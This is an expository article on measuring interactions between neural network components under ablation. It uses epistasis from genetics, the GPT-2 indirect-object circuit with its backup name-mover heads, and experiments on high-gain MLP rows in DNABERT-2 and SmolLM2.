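# Measuring interactions between neural network components under ablation

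## Ablation, and what it means for effects to add up

Ablation means replacing the output of part of a trained neural network with a value that carries no information about the current input, then measuring how much worse the network performs. A large drop suggests that the part matters for the task, and no drop suggests that it doesn't. But if two parts do the same job, removing either one doesn't hurt performance, while removing both may hurt it a lot. If two parts depend on each other, removing both hurts performance no more than removing one. Either way, the effect of removing both parts differs from the sum of their individual effects, and testing parts one at a time can't reveal this. Geneticists, statisticians and game theorists all encountered versions of this problem before anyone ablated a language model, and each field has its own way of measuring the discrepancy.

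According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), the computer scientist Allen Newell brought the word "ablation" into engineering as a name for analysing a system by removing components and watching how its performance changes. Neuroscientists were already using the method. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to lesion studies, in which a deficit after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region helps to produce the impaired behaviour. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) borrowed the method from neuroscience to look for similar organisation in image classifiers. Many "ablation studies" in machine learning instead aim to show that a newly added module improves a design. The researchers who use ablation to interpret networks now work mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a network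 performs by studying its internal parts.

### The residual stream

Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps that follow in a way that interpretability researchers have widely adopted. Each token's position has a running sum, the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Every layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with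 higher logits get higher probabilities of coming next.

Attention layers and MLP layers do the adding. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and it sums their outputs. Each head moves information between positions. At each position, it forms a query, compares it with a key from every position up to and including the current one, and uses the resulting weights to blend content from those positions into the current one. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and much of this research still uses, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads, and 12 MLP layers.

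The effects of ablations on the final score need not add up, even though components add their outputs to the residual stream. The effects would very nearly add up if each component's output went only to the logits, but it also becomes input to every later layer, and later layers are not linear. Attention weights come from an exponential function whose results are normalised to sum to one, MLP layers apply a nonlinear activation function, and a normalisation step rescales the stream before each layer. When an early head is ablated, the later heads receive a different sum, attend to different positions and write different vectors.

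### Damage and interaction

A component here is any part of a network that an experimenter can intervene on separately, such as a head, a whole MLP layer, a row of a weight matrix or a learned feature. To ablate it, the experimenter runs the network, overwrites the component's output and lets everything downstream recompute. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, require the replacement value in a full ablation to be statistically independent of the input. It can be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on a randomly drawn input, and these choices can give quite different results. Li and Janson measure a component's importance as the gap in performance between the intact and ablated networks.

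That gap is the damage, d. For a single component i,

d(i) = score of the intact network − score with i ablated,

and d(i, j) is the damage from ablating i and j in the same run, with the same notation for larger sets. If the score is a loss, where lower is better, the damage is the increase in loss. Damage can be negative, since some components make a network worse at a particular task.

A set of components is additive if, for every subset of it, the joint damage equals the sum of the single damages. The words "every subset" matter, because an excess in one pair and a shortfall in another can cancel in the total. For a single pair, the departure from additivity is the pairwise interaction:

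d(i, j) − d(i) − d(j).

The pair is super-additive when the interaction d(i, j) − d(i) − d(j) is positive, meaning the joint damage exceeds the sum of the single damages, and sub-additive when it is negative. Rearranged as [d(i, j) − d(j)] − d(i), the interaction is the damage from losing i once j has gone, minus the damage from losing i in the intact network. It therefore measures how much the importance of i depends on the presence of j and, by symmetry, how much the importance of j depends on the presence of i. With three or more components, the single damages and pairwise interactions may not account for all of the joint damage. The remainder is a higher-order interaction, which experiments on pairs alone cannot detect.

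### Why researchers ablate one component at a time

The plainest reason is the number of experiments. Ablating each head of GPT-2 small in turn takes 144 experiments, ablating every pair takes 10,296 more, and there are more than 10^43 possible combinations. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) credits Sietsma and Dow (1988) with the idea of removing pairs and groups of neurons to check for redundancy, and notes that this "can then become combinatorially expensive".

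In an influential early application of ablation to transformers, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, took a model that translates English into French and replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros. Of the 96 heads in the encoder, the part that processes the English sentence, only 8 changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 improved it. The paper called a head important if removing it made the model significantly worse, and "redundant given the rest of the model" if removing it made little difference. A head that is redundant in this sense is redundant only while every other head stays in place, a condition that is easy to forget.

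Ablation also has a philosophical justification. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that interpretability research mostly takes for granted the counterfactual theory of causation that David Lewis formalised in 1973. On that theory, an event E depends causally on C if E would occur given C and would not occur without it. Ablation tests the second condition directly by running the network without C, so it gives better evidence than a correlation between a component's activity and the network's behaviour. Mueller notes that the test fails under overdetermination. When several causes are each sufficient for an effect, removing only one leaves the effect in place, so the test misses them all. Lewis later held that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

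The standard tools also tend to test components one at a time. Many of them use activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the search for a circuit, the set of components and connections responsible for some behaviour. The procedure overwrites each candidate connection, runs the network and compares the outputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an exploratory stage that patches components one by one, followed by a confirmatory stage that patches many together to see whether the proposed circuit suffices. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls activation patching and its derivatives the field's de facto standard for attributing causal responsibility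 to components.

The confirmatory stage does not correct the omission. If a network contains two identical circuits and either is enough to produce the behaviour, a researcher who has found one can remove everything else and the behaviour will remain, so the test passes and the second circuit goes unreported.

### Three components and eight masks

A very small network makes the problem concrete. It has three components, A, B and C, and its score on some task is

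score = 2·max(a, b) + c,

where each lower-case letter equals 1 if the corresponding component stays in place and 0 if the experimenter ablates it. A and B can each do a job worth 2 points, and one of them is enough. C does a separate job worth 1. A list of the three letters' values is a mask, and with three components there are eight masks, few enough to try them all.

| Ablated | a, b, c | Score | Damage | Sum of single damages |
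|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A and C | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Ablating A, B and C one at a time gives damages of 0, 0 and 1, but deleting both A and B lowers the score by 2 points, or two thirds. The whole loss comes with the second deletion, whichever of the two is deleted first. The usual rule looks only at single ablations, so it wrongly implies that C is the only component that matters.

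The pairwise interaction of A and B is 2 − 0 − 0 = +2. The other two pairs have interactions of zero, so C is independent of both A and B. The single damages sum to 1 and the pairwise interactions sum to 2. Together they equal 3, the damage from ablating all three components, so this network has no third-order interaction. The damage in all eight rows can be calculated from two numbers, the single damage for C and the interaction between A and B.

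Suppose the network also contained a component D that did nothing. Its single damage would be 0, the same as A's, so single damage could not distinguish the two. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger version of this point in *Conditional Co-Ablation* for backups that are completely dormant in the intact network. Such a backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, the output's sensitivity to it and its single-ablation effect, so no score built from those measurements can separate them. Only removing the component that the backup covers for reveals the difference.

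### Independent, backup and serial arrangements

A and B illustrate a backup arrangement, one of three simple ways two components can combine. Components can also contribute independently, each adding its own amount to the score, or work in series, with one using what the other produces, so that the job needs both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the backup arrangement an OR gate, the serial one an AND gate and the independent one an ADDER, and propose that any circuit breaks down into combinations of the three. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise describe a later head that depends on an earlier one as AND, and redundant backup heads as OR.

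In the table below every arrangement starts with an intact score of 2 and ends at 0 with both components gone.

| Arrangement | Score | d(A) | d(B) | d(A, B) | Interaction, on components ablated | Interaction, on components kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 (additive) | 0 |
| Backup (either suffices) | 2·max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 (super-additive) | −2 |
| Serial (both needed) | 2·min(a, b) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 (sub-additive) | +2 |

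The joint damage is the same in all three rows, but adding the single damages would predict 2 for the independent pair, 0 for the backup pair and 4 for the serial pair. The sum misses the damage from losing both backups and counts the serial pair's damage twice.

The last column needs explaining, because it causes real confusion between papers. Measures that come from game theory usually start from a value v assigned to the components present. For a pair, the joint effect that *Faith-Shap* (2022) uses, the discrete derivative, compares i and j together with each of them separately: v(both) − v(i only) − v(j only) + v(neither), with the other components in some fixed state. Writing the damages out as differences of scores gives

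d(i, j) − d(i) − d(j) = −[v(both) − v(i only) − v(j only) + v(neither)],

provided that the other components stay in place throughout. The two measures have the same size and opposite signs. A backup pair is super-additive in damage because the second loss hurts more than the first, and sub-additive in value because the second component to arrive contributes less than the first. The reversal holds for pairs but not for every order: for three components the signs agree again, and they go on alternating as the sets grow.

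The sign of an interaction can also depend on which other components are working. *shapiq* (2024), a software package for interaction measures, includes the Möbius interactions, which build up from a network with everything removed and so measure how A and B combine when nothing else is working. It also describes the co-Möbius transform, which exchanges "kept" and "removed" in the same game and so measures how A and B combine when everything else is working. In the three-component network, both measures give −2 because C is independent of A and B, and only the interaction measured on damage has the opposite sign, +2. In a network with higher-order interactions, the two measures can differ in size and even in sign, and the damage interaction may then have the same sign as the Möbius interaction.

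Real networks are seldom this simple. For example, a backup may do only part of the job. If the score is the larger of 2a and 1.5b, ablating A lowers the score by 0.5, ablating B doesn't change it, and ablating both lowers it by 2, which gives an interaction of +1.5. The pair is still super-additive, but now only B looks useless when ablated alone.

The sign of an interaction also doesn't identify its cause. Suppose a component N lowers the score by 1, but only while A is present, so that the score is 2a − a·n. The intact network scores 1. Ablating A lowers the score by 1, ablating N raises it by 1 (a damage of −1), and ablating both lowers it by 1. The interaction is the joint damage minus the two separate damages, 1 − 1 − (−1) = +1. This is super-additive, like the backup pair, though neither component backs up the other. "Super-additive" and "sub-additive" describe only the measurement,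 so showing that one component is another's backup takes further evidence about what each of them does.

### The indirect object task and its circuit

Researchers have a good deal of that evidence for one behaviour of GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the model continues a prompt like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model mainly by logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

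The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token and easy to score, and because earlier work provides a circuit to check findings against. GPT-2 small is far smaller than current models, but it is useful for measuring interactions because people already know so much about its parts.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model in effect lists the names in the sentence, removes the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. They worked backwards from the logits, looking for heads that directly affected the output, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. When they ablated the heads outside it, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

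| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use the previous-token heads' record to give the same signal by another route |
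| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute little normally; take over when the name movers are gone |

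The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. These heads affect the output only indirectly, by writing into the queries of the name movers and so changing where the name movers attend.

The evidence behind the labels varies. It is strong for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues simulated each one attending perfectly to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers passed the opposite test, in which the name should be among the bottom five predictions. It is less clear why a model would contain heads that lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge against confident mistakes. They ran fewer checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads.

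"Backup name mover" is the loosest of the seven labels. Wang and colleagues discovered the group only when they ablated all three name movers at once. They then kept the eight heads outside the other groups whose direct effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

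Together with the sign table, these roles predict the signs of some interactions. Name movers and their backups should be super-additive. An S-inhibition head and the earlier heads that supply its signal form a chain, so they should be sub-additive. The description doesn't determine the sign for the duplicate-token and induction heads. Both groups send information about the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads, and whether their contributions add up or either one would be enough has to be measured.

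## Epistasis as a measure of joint ablation effects

For more than a century, geneticists have asked whether the separate contributions of genes add up. They call a failure to add up epistasis, and the pairwise interaction d(i, j) − d(i) − d(j) is a standard way to measure it. William Bateson coined the word in 1909, drawing on experiments that *Clinical Implications of Digenic Inheritance and Epistasis in Primary Immunodeficiency Disorders* describes. He and Reginald Punnett crossed white-flowered peas with each other and got only purple-flowered offspring. When they crossed these offspring, the next generation had purple and white flowers in a 9 to 7 ratio, which they could not explain with a single gene. Pea plants make the purple pigment with two enzymes that work one after the other, so a plant needs working genes for both to have purple flowers. A quarter of the last generation lacks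 the first enzyme and, independently, a quarter lacks the second, so 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the plants have both and are purple.

In ablation terms, the two genes are arranged in series. If purple scores 1 and white scores 0, disabling either gene or both causes damage of 1, so the interaction is −1. Once one gene is disabled, the state of the other makes no visible difference. Bateson used "epistasis" to refer to this masking of one gene's effect by another.

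Ronald Fisher later used the word "epistacy" for any departure from additivity in the effects of two or more genes on a measured quantity. *Link Functions in Multi-Locus Genetic Models* argues that the two ideas are different and that conflating them has confused the field. *A Developmental Systems Perspective on Epistasis* describes the biologist Patrick Phillips's distinction between compositional epistasis (Bateson's sense), statistical epistasis (Fisher's), and functional epistasis, which concerns how genes act on one another at the molecular level. Statistical epistasis is a property of a population, so it depends on how common each gene variant is. Ablation experiments usually calculate the departure from additivity that Fisher described, but for a single known individual, as in Bateson's setting.

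Large experiments on double mutants came much later. *Extracting quantitative genetic interaction phenotypes from matrix combinatorial RNAi* lists several automated methods for combining deletions in yeast, and notes that a gene's pattern of interactions with many other genes strongly indicates what it does. The most extreme result is synthetic lethality, in which a cell survives losing either of two genes but not both.

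Towlson and Barabási (2019), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, applied this idea to neurons. They cite an earlier experiment in which destroying two classes of neurons, AVA and AVD, left the worm unable to move backwards, though destroying either class alone did not. They then used a mathematical model of the worm's wiring to predict the effect of removing each of 38,781 pairs of neurons. The model predicted that removing any one of 5,428 pairs would make the worm lose independent control of at least one muscle. Only 57 of those pairs consisted of neurons that the model predicted would be harmless to remove individually. If real networks resemble this model, an experimenter who tests a few pairs at random will probably miss pairs like these 57.

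### From genes to components

The correspondence with neural networks is close:

| Genetics | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Gene, or position in a protein | Component |
| Deletion or other mutation | Ablation |
| Wild type (the unmutated form) | Intact network |
| Genotype | Mask |
| Double mutant | Two components ablated in one run |
| Fitness or another measured trait | Score |

One difference is only a matter of bookkeeping: geneticists often record fitness rather than damage, which reverses the sign of a pairwise interaction.

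A deeper difference is that the experimenter must choose what an ablated attention head writes to the residual stream, because a network has no natural "mutant" activation. When a geneticist deletes a gene, the organism lacks the protein, and no such choice is needed. Genetics has a milder version of this problem. *Expression Profiles Reveal Parallel Evolution of Epistatic Interactions Involving the CRP Regulon in Escherichia coli* points out that most systematic studies used deletions and other knockouts, and that their results may not carry over to the mutations that matter in evolution.

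The experimenter also chooses the score. Towlson and Barabási note that synthetic lethality always depends on a choice of trait, though for single cells this is usually growth or survival. For some biological traits, there is a reason to expect additivity. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, give the example of the free energy of binding between two proteins, where the effects of independent mutations add up. For other traits, they say, researchers have to justify the scale before calling anything epistasis. Neural networks have no comparable quantity. Loss, accuracy and logit difference are all reasonable scores, and a nonlinear score can make components appear to interact when they don't.

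### Magnitude, sign and reciprocal sign epistasis

The size of an interaction doesn't show whether it changes the direction of a component's effect. Comparing d(i) with d(i, j) − d(j), the damage that ablating i adds when j is already ablated, does show this. Geneticists distinguish three cases. In magnitude epistasis, both components' effects change in size but keep their direction. In sign epistasis, one component's effect changes direction, and in reciprocal sign epistasis, both do.

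| Type | d(A) | d(B) | d(A, B) | A's damage once B has gone | B's damage once A has gone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Sign | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Reciprocal sign | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The last two rows have the same interaction, but a researcher would draw different conclusions from them. In the sign row, B helps the network whether or not A is present, while A helps only when B is present. In the reciprocal row, each component helps only when the other is present, and a network with neither performs as well as one with both.

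MLP layers 1 and 2 in GPT-2 small show magnitude epistasis. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a task in which the model has to complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year, and scored it by how much it favoured later years over earlier ones. Ablating MLP 1 lowered this score by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is +0.216, so ablating MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.590 when MLP 2 is already ablated. The single ablations correctly show that both layers help, but understate their effects.

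Poelwijk and colleagues' data include a case of reciprocal sign epistasis, though they don't use the term. Two of the three mutations they analysed are H372A, in a protein called PSD95, and T-2F, in the short peptide it binds. Each mutation weakens binding on its own, but adding the other largely restores it. Higher free energy means weaker binding, so a rise in free energy corresponds to damage. Alone, T-2F raises free energy by 2.22 kilocalories per mole and H372A raises it by 2.05. But H372A lowers it by about 1.7 if T-2F is already present, and T-2F lowers it by about 1.5 if H372A is.

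Reciprocal sign epistasis matters for any procedure that removes parts one at a time and keeps a removal only if performance does not drop. In the reciprocal row of the table, removing either A or B alone lowers performance, so such a procedure would restore each part and stop, even though the network can do without the pair.

### Interactions of any order

The definition extends to larger sets by asking the same question again. For three components, take the pairwise interaction of i and j measured with k ablated, and subtract the pairwise interaction of i and j measured with k in place. Written out in damages, this third-order interaction is

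I(i, j, k) = d(i, j, k) − d(i, j) − d(i, k) − d(j, k) + d(i) + d(j) + d(k).

For a set S of any size, the rule is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · d(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of components in S and the damage of the empty set is 0. This pattern of alternating signs is inclusion–exclusion. For a single component, I(i) is just d(i), and for a pair, I(i, j) is the pairwise interaction.

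The interactions contain exactly the same information as the damages, because adding them up gives the damages back:

d(A) = Σ I(S), summed over all non-empty subsets S of A.

This holds because each d(T) occurs in the sum on the right once for every set S that contains T and lies within A, with a plus sign if S has an even number of members outside T and a minus sign if it has an odd number. Unless T is A itself, there are as many plus signs as minus signs, so d(T) cancels and only d(A) remains. Mathematicians call this a Möbius expansion. Here it starts from the intact network, unlike the Möbius interactions in the shapiq package.

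For the three-component network with score 2·max(a, b) + c, the only nonzero terms are I(C) = 1 and I(A, B) = 2.

Predicting the triple mutant's binding in the protein data requires every term. The three single effects sum to +4.86, the three pairwise interactions sum to −6.79, and the third-order interaction is +1.67. The total is −0.26, which matches the measured change of −0.28 apart from rounding. The triple mutant therefore binds slightly more tightly than the original, although each mutation alone weakens binding. The single effects alone would predict much weaker binding, while adding only the pairwise interactions would give −1.93, which overestimates how tightly the mutant binds.

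Poelwijk and colleagues point out that interactions can also be absent at low orders and present at high ones. Suppose three components can each do the same job, so that the score is 2·max(a, b, c). Ablating any one or two of them leaves the score unchanged, so all single-ablation effects and pairwise interactions are zero, and the whole loss of 2 from ablating all three is a third-order interaction. A researcher who had tested every pair would still conclude that none of the three matters.

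Few studies of neural networks have ablated three components in every combination. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) did so for a model trained on the activity of genes in individual cells. It took eight sets of three learned features, mostly chosen from the same biological pathway, and measured how all seven combinations of ablations changed features in a later layer. A companion study by Kendiukhov had found sub-additive effects in all 20 of the pairs it tested, and the new measurements found that the effects were even more sub-additive with three features. Both studies describe sub-additivity as redundancy. This can mislead, because ablating two features that back each other up does more damage than the sum of ablating each alone, which is a super-additive effect. Sub-additive effects fit better with features that lie on the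 same path, or with a later feature that the first ablation has already reduced almost as far as it can go.

### One reference state or an average over many

All the interactions so far use the intact network as the baseline. Geneticists call this a reference-based definition, with the wild type as the reference. The alternative is to average over backgrounds, where a background is a choice of which other components to ablate. The background-averaged effect of i is the damage that ablating i adds, averaged over all backgrounds. The background-averaged interaction of i and j is the amount by which ablating one changes the damage added by the other, averaged over all backgrounds.

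The two definitions give different accounts of the three-component network:

| | From the intact network | Averaged over backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | +2 | +2 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A does no damage in the two backgrounds where B is intact and 2 units of damage in the two where B is ablated, for an average of 1. Averaging therefore gives A, B and C equal importance, while single ablations of the intact network show an effect only for C. The averages describe deviations from the mean damage over all masks and don't sum to the joint damage. With suitable weights, they become coefficients in the Walsh–Fourier basis, which the functional ANOVA also uses.

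Poelwijk and colleagues prefer the average over backgrounds as a general description of a system. In their protein data, the mutation T-2F changes the free energy by about +2.2, −0.1, −1.5 and −2.2 in the four possible backgrounds. It looks harmful in the wild type, where the change is +2.2, but its average effect is −0.41. They also analysed four mutations in a potassium channel. Measured from the wild type, the mean size of the interactions rises with their order, from 6.9 for single mutations to 7.9 for pairs, 11.1 for triples and 19.1 for all four. Averaging over backgrounds shrinks the lower orders to 2.0 or less but leaves the fourth-order interaction at 19.1, which suggests that the four positions work as one unit.

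Researchers now disagree about which definition to use. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that reference-based analysis makes proteins look more complicated than they are. In their simplest example, one of four genotypes has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. Single mutations explain between 0% and 67% of the variance, depending on which genotype is treated as the wild type. They also object that measurement errors accumulate in higher-order interactions. An interaction of order n combines 2^n measurements, so if each has an independent error of typical size σ, the interaction has an error of σ·2^(n/2). With three components, that is 2.8 times the error in one measurement. When they reanalysed 20 datasets with a method that uses averages and corrects for the limited range of the measurements, single effects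 and pairwise interactions explained a median of 96% of the variance.

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, replied to an earlier version of that work. They agree that subtracting individual measurements is a fragile method, but say that most of the original studies had fitted reference-based models by least squares. A least-squares model with interactions up to a given order makes the same predictions in reference-based or averaged form, and a linear formula converts one set of coefficients into the other. Their example is the same kind of four-genotype landscape. Measured from the wild type, it has no single-mutation effects and an interaction of 1, while in the averaged form the same landscape has all four coefficients equal to 1/4. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, treat the wild-type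 and average-based versions as two "gauges", a physics term for different parameter values that produce identical predictions.

Dupic and colleagues are right about this equivalence, though it fails when the fitting method penalises large coefficients, as many do. They also point out that high-order interactions can be widespread and still add little to the variance explained, so the 96% does not show that they are rare. "Reference-free" coefficients also depend on which mutations a researcher chooses to vary, since they all change if one is added to the study or held fixed. Dupic and colleagues advise choosing the form that suits the research question. *Biophysical trade-offs in antibody evolution are resolved by conformation-mediated epistasis* fits both forms and presents the reference-based one, because its subject is how an antibody changed from a particular ancestor.

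Most ablation studies are also about a particular network, and people use that network intact, so there is more reason to treat the intact model as the reference than an arbitrary protein sequence. The argument from noise is weaker as well, because running the same network on the same inputs normally gives the same score, and the main uncertainty comes from the choice of inputs. Full averaging has a further problem. Poelwijk and colleagues point out that most combinations of mutations in a protein don't work at all, so averaging over them reveals little about natural systems. Similarly, a mask drawn at random from all masks of GPT-2 small's heads ablates about 72 of the 144, and few researchers want to know what a head does in a network that damaged. Averaging over masks with only a few ablations is a compromise, and it would still give credit to components like A and B.

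Averaging over backgrounds can also hide interactions. If two components have an interaction of +1 in half of the backgrounds and −1 in the other half, the average is zero. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* averages the squares instead, which gives 1 here but loses the sign.

### High-gain rows in text and DNA models

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, applied the genetic definition directly to trained networks. They ablated rows of the last weight matrix in an MLP layer. Each row computes one number in the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, and ablating the row sets that number to zero. Earlier work had found "super weights", single parameters whose removal can severely damage a language model's performance. Tzanakakis and colleagues asked whether rows with unusually large outputs were generally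 important, and what happened when they removed several.

The researchers first ablated single rows in 22 models, 16 trained on text and 6 on DNA. Before measuring any damage, they chose one row with an extreme output in each model and compared it with five random rows from the same layer. Ablating the chosen row did more damage than the median control in 20 of the 22 models. The change in loss ranged from a 0.8% fall to a 699% rise, and neither the size of a row's weights nor their concentration in one direction reliably predicted it. The researchers then examined a few sets of rows in more detail to look for interactions.

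One set came from DNABERT-2, a model trained to fill in hidden stretches of DNA. On 256 segments of the human genome, ablating row 264 of layer 9 raised the loss by 0.0218, and ablating row 294 of the same layer raised it by 0.0064. Ablating both raised it by 2.0400. The pairwise epistasis is

2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = +2.0118,

and the joint damage is about 72 times the sum of the single damages. This is what a pair of backups would look like, though the loss alone can't establish that the rows do the same job.

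The epistasis depended heavily on the strength of the ablation. It fell to +0.0528 when Tzanakakis and colleagues halved the two rows instead of zeroing them. If the interaction had been proportional to the product of the two reductions, halving the rows would have left a quarter of it, about 0.50. The measured value is roughly a tenth of that, so most of the interaction appears only when the rows are nearly or entirely zeroed. The researchers warn that full ablation can cause a network to fail nonlinearly.

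To find out whether interactions mattered beyond this one pair, they took ten high-gain rows of DNABERT-2 and measured 118 combinations of two or more ablations at each strength. They fitted predictive models to 78 of the combinations, tuned them on 20 and held out the other 20 for testing. The four models, F0 to F3, make progressively weaker assumptions. The table gives their R² on the held-out combinations, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average damage. Each figure is the median over 100 random splits of the combinations, with the range that covers 95% of the results in brackets.

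| Model | Prediction | R², rows halved | R², rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | Sum of the measured single damages | −0.21 (−0.45 to 0.06) | −0.45 (−1.14 to −0.05) |
| F1 | The same sum, multiplied by one fitted constant | 0.30 (−0.35 to 0.57) | 0.31 (−0.33 to 0.69) |
| F2 | Sum of one fitted effect per row | 0.55 (0.26 to 0.70) | 0.56 (0.33 to 0.70) |
| F3 | F2 plus a fitted term for each of the 45 pairs | 0.92 (0.79 to 0.96) | 0.76 (0.49 to 0.88) |

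F0, which adds up the single damages, predicts worse than guessing the average regardless of which rows are missing. F2 is also additive but does much better, largely because it averages each row's effect over the tested networks, where other rows are missing too, while F0 measures it from the intact network. F3 has a lower average error than F2 in all 100 divisions at both ablation strengths. On the division used for the paper's main result, R² rises from 0.517 with F2 to 0.888 with F3 when the rows are halved, and from 0.581 to 0.790 when they are zeroed.

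Rows 264 and 294 had the largest of the 45 pair coefficients at both strengths, even though the 118 combinations did not include the direct test of that pair. This is good evidence that the interaction is real. The 100 divisions are weaker evidence than 100 independent tests would be, because they all reuse the same 118 measurements. F3 estimates 55 coefficients from only 78 combinations, so the variation it leaves unexplained could come from higher-order interactions or from too little data.

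The most surprising interaction was in SmolLM2-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Tzanakakis and colleagues ablated 36 of the 2,048 rows in layer 7 one at a time and found two that were catastrophic alone. Removing row 227 raised the loss by 698.9%, and removing row 161 raised it by 287.2%. Row 749, whose largest output was more than five times that of row 161, cost only 2.2%. They then ablated the three rows in pairs:

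| Rows ablated | Sum of single increases in loss | Joint increase in loss | Interaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | −287.3 |

Ablating row 161 raises the loss to nearly four times its normal value. Ablating row 749 does slight harm in the intact network, but when row 161 is also ablated, it brings the loss almost back to normal. This reversal is sign epistasis on a large scale. The other two pairs show magnitude epistasis, with opposite signs.

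A programming mistake could easily produce such a result. If the code restored row 161 when it ablated row 749, the joint ablation would remove only row 749 and raise the loss by about 2.2%, very close to the 2.1% in the table. Tzanakakis and colleagues therefore wrote a second implementation that kept separate copies of the rows and checked the intact loss after every restoration. It exactly reproduced the results for all three single ablations and all three pairs. The order of ablation made no difference, and the intact loss after restoration matched the original to ten significant figures.

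The numbers fit a simple pattern in which row 749 does harm unless row 161 is there to prevent it. Let g and h equal 1 while rows 161 and 749, respectively, are in place and 0 once they are ablated, and let the score be −287·(1 − g)·h. Ablating row 161 alone then causes damage of 287, while ablating row 749 alone or both rows together causes none. The interaction is −287, as negative as in a serial pair, but neither row passes anything to the other. How row 161 might prevent the harm is unknown. The two rows' weights point in more similar directions than those of any other pair among the layer's 200 largest rows, which is evidence against the rows having opposite weights and cancelling each other's output. Tzanakakis and colleagues propose no mechanism and say that finding one would take experiments on the activations, which they did not run.

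They also did not ablate all three rows together, so the third-order interaction is unknown. If it were zero, ablating all three would cause an increase of about 653%, the sum of the single and pairwise terms. That is less than the increase from ablating row 227 alone. One more run would test this prediction.

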